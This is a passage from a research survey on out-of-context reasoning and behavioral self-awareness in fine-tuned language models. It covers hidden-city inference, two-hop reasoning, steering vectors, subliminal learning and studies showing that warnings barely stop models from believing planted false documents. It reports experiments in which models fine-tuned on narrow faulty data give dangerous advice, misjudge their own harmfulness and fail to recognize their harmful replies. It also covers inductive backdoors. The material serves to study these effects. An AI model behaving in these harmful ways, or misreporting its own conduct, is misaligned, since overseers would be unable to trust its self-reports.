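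| Unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

No document stated that TechNews was more reliable, so the model must have learned this from the pattern of agreement. Early attempts to make models act on the more reliable outlet's version were inconclusive, so the result covers only recall of the descriptions.

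The training data also included the BusinessNews descriptions, but a model asked what a chatbot does will mostly give the TechNews version. A researcher who took this answer as a report of what the model had read would miss half of the material, because "What does this chatbot do?" and "What did your training documents state about this chatbot?" can have different correct answers.

### Recognizing Pangolin from its replies

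GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, and Evans recommends the 2023 papers mainly for their designs and concepts. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) returned to Pangolin with GPT-4o and tested the reverse inference, from a chatbot's behaviour to its name. They fine-tuned the model on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which answers only "yes" or "no", always wrongly) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). They then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies were, for example, all in German, and asked for its name and how it behaved.

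GPT-4o named Pangolin more often after German replies than without them, and more often than it named the other two chatbots. Control models that had not trained on the descriptions never identified themselves as any of the chatbots. The name matters because a model can describe the behavior by reading the conversation, but only the training documents link German to "Pangolin".

The models mostly failed the other tests. GPT-4o did not reliably recognize Albatross or Axolotl, and the smaller GPT-4o mini recognized none of the three. GPT-4o even became less likely to call itself Axolotl after a run of vowel-heavy replies. The Axolotl descriptions had still affected GPT-4o, however. When Imran and colleagues trained it on examples with a steadily rising share of vowel words, a version already trained on the descriptions took up the habit more strongly than one that was not.

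### Working out a hidden city from distances

In all the Pangolin experiments, some document states the fact and the model has to apply it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the statement as well. Their setup begins with a hidden value *z*. One procedure generates the training documents from *z*, and another generates the test questions:

$$d_1, \ldots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

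No single document reveals *z*, and the questions differ in form from the documents. A model can do well on the questions only if it has inferred *z* from many documents.

In the best-known task, *z* is the identity of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave each city a random code, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each training example gave either the distance or the compass direction between a coded city and another city, such as the 11,800 kilometers between City 50337 and Santiago.

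The researchers compared each coded city with 500 known cities and the four other coded ones, by distance and by direction. They added one question about its distance from itself and wrote every question in five ways, which gives

$$(500 \times 2 + 4 \times 2 + 1) \times 5 = 5{,}045$$

examples per city, or 25,225 in total. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no nearby town could give the answer away. The researchers also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometers, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure memorized in pretraining.

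A single distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third can show which point is correct. The random shifts turn each circle into a band about 400 kilometers wide, so locating the city takes many bands.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with new codes each time. When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one in 56% of their answers on average, excluding refusals. In questions that offered the correct local food and four foods from nearby countries, the models put 57% of their probability on the correct one. The shuffled-name baseline would be about 20% for a model that had learned the five cities but not which code stood for which. Five fine-tuned GPT-4 models did much better than GPT-3.5.

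The design made the task easier in two ways. The researchers told the model, in a standing instruction used in both training and testing, that the codes stood for real cities, so it didn't have to work that out. They also chose the cities because they were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered "Istanbul", even after training on distances to other places in Turkey. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. The answer "Paris" therefore reflects both evidence from the documents and a preference for famous places, and the 56% would probably have been lower for five provincial towns.

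### Giving the model the same examples in the prompt

The model might have done no reasoning during training and instead recalled some of the distances when questioned. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put 10, 100 or 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them. Like the fine-tuned models, it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On the city questions, it did no better than the baseline, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference.

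If the model can't work out the city from 200 examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from the few it recalls while answering. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models probably learned the city during training. The evidence is indirect, since fine-tuning used thousands of examples per city and the researchers made no special effort to improve the prompts. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the fine-tuned models.

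Another account, from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), is that such fine-tuning largely amounts to adding a steering vector.

### Functions and coins

The same team tested whether models could state a rule after training only on its outputs. They gave 19 simple functions, such as *x* + 14 or *x* modulo 2, random six-letter names and generated 96,000 short Python programs that printed the functions' outputs for particular inputs. For eight of the functions, some programs also combined functions or added integers to them. No program contained a definition. They then asked the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models to write the definition of each named function.

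The baseline again came from shuffling names. Call the *i*-th definition *z*ᵢ and the *j*-th name *a*ⱼ. The average probability of a particular definition when the question contains a random name is

$$\frac{1}{19^2}\sum_{i=1}^{19}\sum_{j=1}^{19} P(z_i \mid a_j).$$

If the model always answers with one of the 19 correct definitions, its probabilities for each name add up to 1, so the baseline is 1/19, or about 5%. A model that sometimes gives irrelevant answers has a lower baseline, which is easier to beat.

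The models beat the baseline and correctly defined most of the simple functions. In a second experiment, they also succeeded with unusual functions such as *x* + 883, so they were probably not just recognizing functions common in pretraining. They struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as 3*x* + 2. The results were also erratic. The models correctly defined *x* − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success on *x* + 5. They often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so they had learned that the function added a small number but not which one.

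Names made these tasks easier because the model could link its conclusion to a name. In a version without names, each model trained on a mixture of two functions and then had to pick that pair from a list. The models did poorly, though better than the baseline.

A task with biased coins shows that a model's report can track its training data and still be useless as an answer. Each document recorded a single flip. Half of the models were fine-tuned on flips of coins that favored one side with probability 0.7, and the other half on coins that did so with probability 0.8. Telling these apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips. Every model preferred the answer 0.8, so the answers didn't distinguish the two groups. But models trained on the 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and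 all eight GPT-4 models.

The models had also learned a stronger bias than the data contained. When predicting flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they gave heads a probability above 90%, so a model that accurately reported its own expectations would have overstated the bias in its training data.

### Combining facts from separate documents

The question about Quellmouth's mayor requires the model to combine two planted facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with invented couples. One training example might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. They made 693 such pairs of facts and, for 450 of them, included the combined question in the training data to teach the models how to answer questions of this kind.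 They tested the models on the other 243.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could generally combine them when allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance. Training Llama 3 to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that it could look them up in the right order, did not help.

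The models could, however, combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, after training on the statement that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. This fits the hidden-city results, because the food questions required the model to combine a newly learned city with existing knowledge of its cuisine.

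Newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. None of these facts were planted, so the scores don't show that newer models could combine two facts from separate planted documents.

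Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes part of the difficulty to fine-tuning itself. Shi trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on changes to known facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required a second step, such as naming the head of state of that person's country. They had answered 51–54% of such questions correctly with the original facts.

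Shi's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model which word to produce in the end, while the second step needs information from the middle layers. In those layers, the model's activations for "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name still resembled those for the old country more than those for the new one in most cases. Shi added a term to the training loss that makes these activations match the ones the model has when it reads the new country's name. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 62–71%, although the training data contained no such questions.

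A researcher who asks only about implied facts could therefore conclude that a model had not learned its documents, even though it could recite every one of them. The Quellmouth model might give the date of the collapse and the mayor's term of office but fail to name the mayor at the time. The researcher could detect this by asking about each fact separately or by letting the model write out its reasoning. If the model names Ada Finch after writing out its reasoning, it may have relied on facts it had just recalled in its answer.

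### Conclusions that go beyond the documents

Models also draw conclusions that their training documents don't support. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five models that the same process produces both correct and false inferences. A model associates two concepts and extends the association to new cases, whether or not the concepts are related. If several invented residents of Quellmouth happened to keep bees, a model might claim that another resident kept them too. This unsupported claim would depend on the training data as much as a correct inference does.

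Sometimes it is unclear what the documents imply. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it only named birds, using outdated 19th-century names. The model then behaved as though it were the 19th century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

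The researchers' tentative explanation compares two ways of fitting the data *D*: a *broad* one, in which the model adopts the 19th century everywhere, and a *narrow* one, in which it does so only for birds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{broad} \mid D)}{P(\text{narrow} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{broad})}{P(D \mid \text{narrow})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}.$$

Both predict the bird names equally well, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the result depends on which was more probable beforehand. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the broad version more probable, because the data includes many 19th-century speakers and presumably none who are Victorian only when discussing birds. If this is right, the answer "38 states" comes partly from the fine-tuning data and partly from what the model learned in pretraining, much as "Istanbul" did.

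### Marking an implied fact against the training set

Suppose a model from the hidden-city experiment outputs, "I was trained on the fact that City 50337 is Paris." This would be wrong about what the documents state, although they do imply that the city is Paris. A researcher who searched the training data would find no document that mentions both City 50337 and Paris, and might count the claim as a false alarm. Another researcher, who checked only whether the code stood for Paris, would count it as a hit. To avoid this inconsistency, the answer key has to list stated facts and implied facts separately.

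The leave-one-out test also needs adjusting. The researcher has to remove all 5,045 examples about City 50337, which should reduce the model's answer to a guess. Because the answer depends on the whole set, the model could not correctly identify any single document as its source. An accurate report would be something like "My training data gave distances from City 50337 to other cities, and they fit Paris." Treutlein and colleagues tested whether their models could name the city, but not whether the models could describe the examples they had learned it from.

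A researcher could test this by training a second model on documents that state outright which city each code stands for. Both models should answer "Paris", but only the second should answer yes when asked whether a training document named the city. If both answer yes equally often, the models can't report whether they read the fact or inferred it. The researcher would have to replace the original standing instruction, which also told the model that it had access to a database of the cities' real names. No such database existed, but a model given that instruction might well cite the database when asked how it knew the answer.

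## Describing a trained behavior, and where the description comes from

The hidden-city documents implied a fact about the world, but training examples can also imply a fact about the model. Hundreds of examples in which the model always takes the gamble imply that it favors risk, without stating it. Behavioral self-awareness is a fine-tuned model's ability to describe a behavior that its training examples showed but never described. It is a kind of out-of-context reasoning, and the term implies nothing about consciousness.

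### Three behaviors and the questions about them

Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced behavioral self-awareness in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), and later researchers have reused their three settings. The simplest uses 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a safe option and a risky one. One question offers a choice between a meme certain to get 100 likes and another that will get either 1,000 or none. Researchers fine-tune the model to answer with the letter of the risky option. They then ask whether it prefers risk or safety, or have it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100.

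In the insecure-code setting, the researchers train the model on programs with security holes, then ask it how secure its code is. The remaining setting is a game called "Make Me Say", in which the model tries to get a user who doesn't know about the game to say a target word, such as "ring". The model fails if it says the word itself or if the user can guess it afterwards. The researchers later ask the model to define the word it wants users to say, or to pick that word from a list of ten.

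Many of these questions require a single word or number as the answer. In a longer answer, a model could first write out a reckless plan or a faulty program and then describe the behavior from what it had written.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three settings on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. They used the smallest possible LoRA adapter, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, and measured the share of answers that described the trained behavior. The share was 1.00 for risky choices, 0.85 for insecure code, and 0.66 and 0.56 for two versions of the game, with the target words "ring" and "spring". A rank-32 adapter on every layer scored 1.00, 0.82, 0.72 and 0.68, in the same order. The rank-1 scores come from the best layer for each setting, which probably inflates them a little.

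If all the models trained on the same behavior, high scores could still reflect a habit of answering "risky". *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* describes a better comparison, in which researchers trained two copies of Gemma 3 12B on the same multiple-choice questions, one on the risky answers and the other on the safe ones. When asked the same ten questions about risk, each copy answered in line with its training. A general idea of how AI models behave can't produce opposite answers to the same question, so these reports did depend on training.

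The ability is patchy all the same, and *Introspection Adapters* calls it unreliable in models without extra training for it.

### Harmful models that call themselves harmful

Fine-tuning on narrow, faulty data can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong answers to trivia questions may start to give dangerous advice and endorse stereotypes. This is a harder test of self-description than the lotteries, because to describe itself as harmful, the model has to go well beyond anything in the trivia data.

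Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, ran this test on GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 800 wrong trivia answers and another on 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then realigned the trivia models with correct answers to the same questions, and the code models with secure code. Counting the three originals and the models from both stages, this gave 15 models.

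To measure harmfulness, they used 320 provocative prompts and kept the most harmful of ten replies to each. For self-assessment, they asked the models in four formats whether they were, for instance, harmless or harmful. In the oddest format, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits. The original models scored close to 0 on both measures, which run from 0 to 1. These are the averages over the three sizes for the other models:

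| Fine-tuning | Harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, self-assessment and measured harmfulness had a strong rank correlation of 0.79, but with so few models, that still allows large mismatches in individual ones, and some appear among the trivia models. GPT-4.1 recovered well, with harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. Average harmfulness across the three sizes was 0.43 after realignment, so mini and nano must still have averaged about 0.55, compared with 0.60 and 0.73 before it. Yet their self-assessments can't have averaged much more than 0.2, because the average for all three sizes was 0.14.

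The two scales are not directly comparable, since one uses the worst of ten replies, but the smaller models' descriptions of themselves improved far more than their behavior did. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to call itself misaligned just as it learns any other behavior, without examining anything. If so, realignment could have changed how the smaller models describe themselves without changing much else.

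In a follow-up, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found mismatches in the harmful models too. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each model a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet when given ten attempts at each test prompt, these models gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the prompts, respectively.

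These models also often failed to identify their harmful output as their own. When asked to pick its own reply from a pair, the insecure-code model chose correctly for 97% of its harmless replies but only 14% of its very harmful ones.

This result may still be compatible with that of Bozoukov and colleagues, whose insecure-code model described its code as insecure 85% of the time. The models differed slightly, and so did the questions. Bozoukov and colleagues asked about the behavior in the training examples, while the question here was about a wider change in character that followed from it. A model might describe the trained behavior correctly but miss the wider change.

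A model's report that it behaves badly should also carry more weight than a report that it behaves well. Blandfort and Pawar found that models expected to behave harmfully less often than AI agents in general, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fine-tuned model that describes itself as harmless may therefore just be giving the usual answer, while a harmful self-description goes against this bias.

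### The HELLO acrostic

When a question allows a long answer, the answer itself can reveal the behavior. In an informal experiment that circulated online, an enthusiast fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten answers whose lines began with H, E, L, L and O. None of the answers mentioned the pattern. When asked what was special about its responses, the model sometimes explained in its second line that every line started with the next letter of "Hello". The original GPT-4o never guessed this.

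But the model had already written an H and an E by its second line, and the question had opened with "hello". Without that greeting, the model gave its explanation no earlier than the third line. The original GPT-4o could also write an acrostic and explain it partway through when instructed to watch the first letter of each line. It could do this even with "howdy". Fine-tuning might similarly have made the model attend to its first letters until it could recognize the word.

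A rarer word would be a better test, because its first two or three letters wouldn't give it away. But the model didn't learn the pattern from ten examples that spelled "ICANSEE", or from a later set of 250. These failures aren't evidence about self-description, since a model can't be expected to describe a behavior it doesn't have. A higher learning rate seemed to help the model learn, but the enthusiast reported no model that could describe a rarer acrostic, so the only success was with the easiest word to guess.

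### One vector for the behavior and the description

The risky-choice models give one-word answers, so they can't be reading the behavior off the page. Wang, Engels and colleagues, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside them. They trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what it added to that layer's output. For token *i*, this is

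$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{adapter}} - h_i^{\text{base}}.$$

They did this for 20 tokens of a training question and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. To compare the directions of two such vectors, they used cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\Delta h_i, \Delta h_j) = \frac{\Delta h_i \cdot \Delta h_j}{\lVert \Delta h_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta h_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For almost all pairs, its absolute value was close to 1. The adapter was adding much the same direction to a question about money as to a passage about Admiral Nelson.

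This suggests that the adapter works like a steering vector. To check, the researchers scaled each Δ*h*ᵢ from the training question to length 1 and averaged them to get a vector *v*. They then removed the adapter and added *v* to the original model:

$$h_i^{\text{steered}} = h_i^{\text{base}} + \alpha v,$$

where *α* sets the strength. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, with no adapter at all, to make the desired answers likelier. Both methods could reproduce the unexpected generalization, including the self-descriptions, although the vectors extracted from adapters were less dependable. The same approach worked for the hidden cities and named functions, where the researchers added the trained vector only at the code name.

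In the risky-choice setting, the extracted vector had a readable meaning. The words closest to the cautious model's vector included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Japanese words for "reduce". *Interim research report* adds that "thrilling" and "exhilarating" lay in the opposite direction. The vector for Tokyo had no readable meaning.

Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that the original model already represents a general concept such as caution and uses it in many tasks. Fine-tuning only has to push the activations toward that concept. Training rewards the resulting change in the model's choices, and the model's answers about itself change as a side effect.

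Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to the other two settings. They took the direction along which the adapter's additions varied most, known as the first principal component, and used it as one steering vector. They trained another, *v*, directly by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\log P(Y_+ \mid X; v),$$

where *X* is a training prompt and *Y*₊ the desired reply. Adding either vector to the original model recovered most or all of the self-descriptions:

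| Change to the original model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The success of a single direction is less surprising with a rank-1 adapter than it was for Wang, Engels and colleagues. When the rank is 1, the matrix *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so for any input *x*

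$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The adapter can only add multiples of *b*. Wang, Engels and colleagues used a rank-64 adapter, whose additions could point in many directions, but found roughly a single direction.

Bozoukov and colleagues also asked whether different behaviors share a "self-awareness" direction. They trained versions of one model on risky choices and on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors. Vectors of the same type had cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01, and the largest absolute value for any pair was 0.27. Subtracting the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors left the risk descriptions almost unchanged, with scores of 0.92 to 1.00. Transfer was also weak, as risk vectors led the model to describe its code as insecure in only 18–22% of answers, and insecure-code vectors led it to describe itself as risk-seeking in about 10%.

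The researchers conclude that the models may be adopting separate self-aware "personas" instead of having one general sense of themselves. But the result would also fit a general ability to examine itself that was already present in the model's original weights, with each vector only adding something for the model to detect. Strong transfer would have been worrying, because a model that called its code insecure after training on lotteries would be wrong unless its code had changed too.

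### Access to a disposition, or likelier words

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a steering vector that changes both a model's choices and its self-descriptions. One interpretation is that the model has some access to its learned disposition and that its self-descriptions draw on that access. Lindsey takes this view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), arguing that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to describe a learned preference for risk. He adds that the steering-vector result suggests a mechanism like the one behind models' apparent detection of injected concepts.

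But the definition used earlier also requires that an outside observer be unable to give the same report, and anyone who read the 288 training answers would call the model risk-seeking.

The other reading is that the vector merely makes words about risk likelier wherever they could fit. To choose its next word, a model compares its final activations *h* with a vector *u* for each word. The odds of "risky" against "safe" are then

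$$\log \frac{P(\text{risky})}{P(\text{safe})} = (u_{\text{risky}} - u_{\text{safe}}) \cdot h.$$

Adding *αv* to *h* changes the difference between the "risky" and "safe" logits by *α*(*u*_risky − *u*_safe) · *v*, which doesn't depend on the question. A model would therefore answer "risky" whether it was asked to describe itself or a stranger. This is a simplification, because the researchers add the vector in a middle layer and the later layers transform it. But it shows how a model's self-description could be correct without the model using any information about itself.

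*Interim research report* tests whether the answers depend on asking about the model by rewriting its ten questions to be impersonal, with no "you". The answers changed little. The report also describes adding the vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn. The vector affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, which gives no sign of a separate awareness mechanism. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but both results are what the likelier-words reading predicts.

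Training may also make a model worse at describing the behavior it was trained on. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to avoid certain ingredients when suggesting dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Training that makes a model less likely to write "peanuts" in a recipe could easily make it less likely to write "peanuts" in a list of things it avoids. However, the failure was specific to listing, and the model's reports were still more accurate than a probe of its activations.

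The best support for the access reading comes from an experiment with 100 imaginary people in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025). The models reported the five numerical weights behind each person's choices with moderate accuracy. A single vector that makes a few words more likely couldn't produce these reports, because the correct numbers differ from person to person. An account based on vectors would need a different vector for each name, as with the coded cities, and some way to turn it into five numbers.

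*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a repetition of this experiment on open models, in which accurate reports of the random preferences appeared only at 32 billion weights. Between an early and a late stage of training, the model's choices improved modestly, to a score of 0.92, while the accuracy of its reports rose sharply, to 0.83. Evidently, a model can't always describe a preference that is strong enough to guide its choices. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the late-stage model responded five or six layers earlier than the early-stage one. They suggest that the model can report a preference only once training has moved that preference to the right place in the network.

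A model can also report accurately without any access to what it is describing. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives the example of fine-tuning that makes a model risk-seeking and separately stores the statement "I am risk-seeking". The report would be true, but the model would keep making it even if the preference vanished. Betley, Bao and colleagues had left open whether the behavior causes the report or the training data cause both.

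The realigned mini and nano models are close to the reverse of this thought experiment. Their harmful behavior mostly remained while their descriptions of it faded, which should not happen if the description simply reflects the disposition.

When one steering vector changes both a model's tendency to choose gambles and its report of that tendency, whether the model has access to its disposition depends partly on what "disposition" means. If it means the vector, the disposition causes the report, because removing the vector would remove both the tendency and the report. If it means the tendency to choose gambles, the disposition and the report are both effects of the vector.

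Blandfort and Pawar give a reason to take the first option seriously. They suggest that models can't report how often they would do something across many situations because no single computation represents that rate. A vector that is active on every token, including the tokens of a question about the model, would avoid this problem.

### Vectors that change only one of them

The one-vector account must also explain why choices and self-descriptions often respond to different vectors. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, without fine-tuning them. They derived vectors from several sources and measured their effects on two gambling games and two personality questionnaires. The table gives the median effect as a multiple of the typical variation among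 random vectors. Anything under 3.5 counts as no clear effect.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors derived from instructions for a particular game affected both. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed components related to surface cues, such as a tendency to pick larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. When they combined a vector for choices with an opposing vector for self-description, the model described itself as cautious while gambling more, or the reverse, in 69–89% of combinations. In a preliminary analysis of their harmful models, Weckauff and colleagues similarly found that the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular.

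This doesn't fit well with the one-vector account, under which a vector taken from the model's own risky choices should change both. But the vector may not represent risk at all. It had a very large effect on the game it came from but only 7% of that effect on the other game, so it could represent something as narrow as turning over more cards.

Betley, Bao and colleagues trained on questions about memes, money and many other topics, which may make fine-tuning produce a more general direction. Their test questions also mention risk explicitly, whereas one of the questionnaires doesn't mention it at all. The one-vector account therefore seems sound for broad training sets and closely related questions, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for every behavior.

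### Why a description of behavior is not a memory of examples

Neither having access to a disposition nor being more likely to produce certain words would amount to remembering training examples. The steering experiments show this clearly. In one question, Bozoukov and colleagues tell the model that researchers have fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and ask which way. The steered original model answers such questions as well as the fine-tuned one does, although nobody has changed its weights. The question already mentions the fine-tuning and the lotteries, so the vector adds only "risky". The answer is no evidence that the model can detect what happened to it, as was the case with the false descriptions that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their steered models.

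A vector might contain more than one word's worth of information, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it contains the memes. Suppose the training data *D* affect a report only through the disposition *v* that they create. Then

$$P(\text{report} \mid v, D) = P(\text{report} \mid v),$$

and any two datasets that create the same disposition lead to the same reports. Asking about the behavior can't tell them apart, however accurate the answer is.

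Many different datasets can lead to the same behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unrelated way. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors, between 517 and 1,279 for each, and each dataset has about 150 questions and answers. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

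If that model reported that it tends to act distressed, it would be right about its behavior, but any of 1,279 datasets in this collection alone could have caused that behavior. If the model then claimed that its training data contained conversations with distressed people, its guess would be reasonable but wrong.

People find it hard to predict how data will affect a model's behavior, even when they can read the data. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to pick which of eight behaviors a dataset would cause, and the researchers picked a correct one 63% of the time. Random guessing would have succeeded 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviors. A frontier model succeeded 86% of the time. A fine-tuned model that has to work backwards from its behavior to data it can't look up would probably have a harder task.

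Some training data bear no visible relation to the behavior they produce. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them can acquire the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a student trained on the output of a steered teacher learns the teacher's steering vector. A student that said it loved owls could be describing itself correctly even though its training data contained only numbers.

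Self-descriptions can also be more useful when a model's behavior differs from what its training data shows. A developer who has the data may care mostly about side effects that nobody would notice by reading the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained adapters to elicit such descriptions in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They count it as a strength that the reports revealed broad misalignment not obvious from the training examples. In a report of training contents, the same answer would be a false alarm if the model said its documents contained the misalignment.

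Researchers could use datasets like those of Ye and colleagues to test directly whether a model retains anything about its training examples beyond the behavior. They could choose two datasets that make a model act equally distressed, one about cooking and the other about spreadsheets, and train a separate copy of the model on each. Both copies should describe themselves the same way. The researchers would then show each copy questions from both datasets, along with similar questions from neither, and ask which ones it was trained on. If each copy picked out the questions from its own dataset, its answers could not have come from the shared behavior.

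## Documents marked false or fictional, and whether the mark is remembered

A model could remember more about a training text than its claims, such as a notice that none of it is true. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on the *Courier* article with a warning above and below it that the Quellmouth bridge never collapsed. The model might learn that the bridge is still standing, or it might learn that the bridge collapsed and remember nothing of the warning. It might also answer that the bridge collapsed but, when asked about its training, add that the article came with a warning. That last answer would be unusually good evidence that the model was reporting its training contents, because a model guessing from its own belief would describe the article as genuine news.

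### Warnings that barely reduce belief

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such warnings using six invented claims, with about 10,000 documents for each. The best-known claim is that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes some of these documents, including Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Strongly worded warnings came before and after the text. One stated that the events had not happened in any form and that no reader should treat them as a factual account.

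Researchers in this field say a model believes a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Fine-tuning on the documents with warnings raised the belief rate of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings, the rate rose to 92.4%, so the warnings reduced the increase by only about 4%.

Models trained on the documents with warnings also applied the false claim about Sheeran to a new question. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the study, the researchers asked who would win a race between Sheeran and someone who runs 100 meters in 12 seconds, and these models answered that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin." Belief also persisted when the warnings were repeated many times, and when the documents were presented as fiction or as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked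 conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as a statement that Noah Lyles had won the real race, worked better but still left an average belief rate of 39.9% across the six claims.

Penman notes that a model given similar documents and warnings in its prompt, without any training on them, understands that it should not believe the claims. The failure after training therefore can't be due to poor reading comprehension.

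Slocum and colleagues had already found the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They began every planted document with a sentence saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, they also summarized the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. In a third version, they said the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan". These warnings reduced belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims.

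The problem extends from facts to behavior. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples of misbehavior labeled as forbidden. The model adopted the behavior at nearly the same rate as one trained on the same examples without the label.

### Why training passes over the warning

The training loss suggests how this can happen. For a warning *w* followed by a document *x*, the total loss is

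$$-\sum_{t}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid w, x_{<t}).$$

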